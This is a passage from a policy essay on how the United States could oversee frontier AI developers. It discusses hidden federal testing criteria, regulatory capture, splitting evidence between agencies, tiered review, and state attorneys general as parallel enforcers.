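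ARI is right about the unspecified criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. But "regularly preventing" is too strong a description of these two cases. Fable was already on the market when the government intervened, GPT-5.6 reached some customers on time, and each restriction ended within three weeks.

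The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no developer can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument is plausible. It can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost its models.

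The Center for American Progress also describes how a president could abuse this power, for instance by letting one political party use a new model before an election or by holding back a competitor of a favored company. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But nobody can tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one without being able to read the standard. The think tank wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts whenever a president restricts a model.

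Pressure came from several sources. Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with officials on the day of the order against Anthropic. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, publicly opposed the restrictions. The companies with the most influence over the rules also knew the most about them, because the administration previewed its framework to big developers but largely left out open-source ones (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

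### Are several bodies harder to win over?

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort examined this question in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a company has private information, and the officials who discover it may hide it in return for favors. Dividing the officials' powers gives each of them only part of the information and less scope to collude, so the public can deter collusion more cheaply. This benefit depends on the risk of capture and would disappear if the officials were certain to be honest.

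Suppose one agency holds both the test log and the access log of a developer that skipped its biological test. A corrupt official there could save the developer a $245 million fine by hiding both logs. If a second agency holds the access log, the official can no longer promise that hiding evidence will save the developer any money, so the developer has less reason to offer a favor.

This works only if either agency can act alone. If both have to agree before anyone fines the developer, the developer can block the fine by winning over just one of them. But if any agency can halt a model, a competitor who wants it stopped can try each agency until one agrees. This is another reason to let each agency investigate and publish, but not halt a model, on its own.

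Two bodies may also depend on the same politicians. A president who appoints the heads of both can replace them both. Japan's two nuclear reviewers had a similar weakness, because they shared reasons to be lenient. To protect against pressure from the White House, at least one body needs funding and appointments that the White House doesn't control.

Moving a case between agencies can make it hard to judge what happened. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data center company and major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. An outsider can't easily tell whether the transfer protected the investigation from pressure or slowed it down.

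Tiers of review create similar uncertainty about who is to blame. After a skipped test, the IVO can say that it sent its report to the regulator, which had the power to look further. The regulator can say that it relied on a licensed expert, and the yearly auditor can say that the model was outside its sample. All three statements may be true, and each organization may have done the job the law gave it.

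A law could reduce this problem by requiring each tier to record which original documents it opened and naming one official who must rule on disputed findings by a set date. If the official misses that date, the IVO's recommendation could go to a court or become public automatically. Investigators would then know whose decision left the model in use.

The United States currently has no such official. The Commerce Department has restricted models, White House offices have negotiated with a developer, and a new task force is considering whether to require companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

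### Parallel enforcers

Letting other authorities enforce the same rules partly compensates for a regulator that is weak or under pressure. State attorneys general are the obvious candidates in the United States. Voters elect most of them, and the president can't dismiss them or cut their budgets. Both the FRONTIER Act and Jayapal's charter plan would give them a role in enforcing federal requirements.

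State attorneys general can also differ politically from the president. In November, Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. An attorney general from the opposing party has a reason to investigate what a friendly federal regulator doesn't. But the rivalry can also encourage weak lawsuits that bring publicity.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could punish developers that break their public promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests this could give the voluntary White House accord some force. But the president appoints the commissioners, so the commission offers less protection against pressure from the White House.

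Developers object that several enforcers will make conflicting demands. One state might accept a repaired filter while another insists that the developer withdraw the model. Most developers would rather not run a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could decide for the whole country. Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force, so developers would face different rules as well as different enforcers.

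More enforcers, like more checkers, also mean more false alarms. Suppose ten attorneys general decide independently whether to sue, and each has a 20% chance of suing over a real violation and a 5% chance of suing an innocent developer. The chance that at least one sues would be 89% for the real violation, but also 40% for the innocent developer. Both figures would be lower if the attorneys general tended to make the same decision.

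Congress could limit the conflict by having every attorney general enforce the same federal text, sending related cases to one court, and requiring that each violation be counted only once toward fines. The attorneys general would still need evidence. Few have staff who can read a test log, and under California's AB 1405 the auditor sends its report only to the developer. Sending every adverse report to a state attorney general as well as the federal regulator would help, because the attorney general could act on a finding that the regulator ignored.
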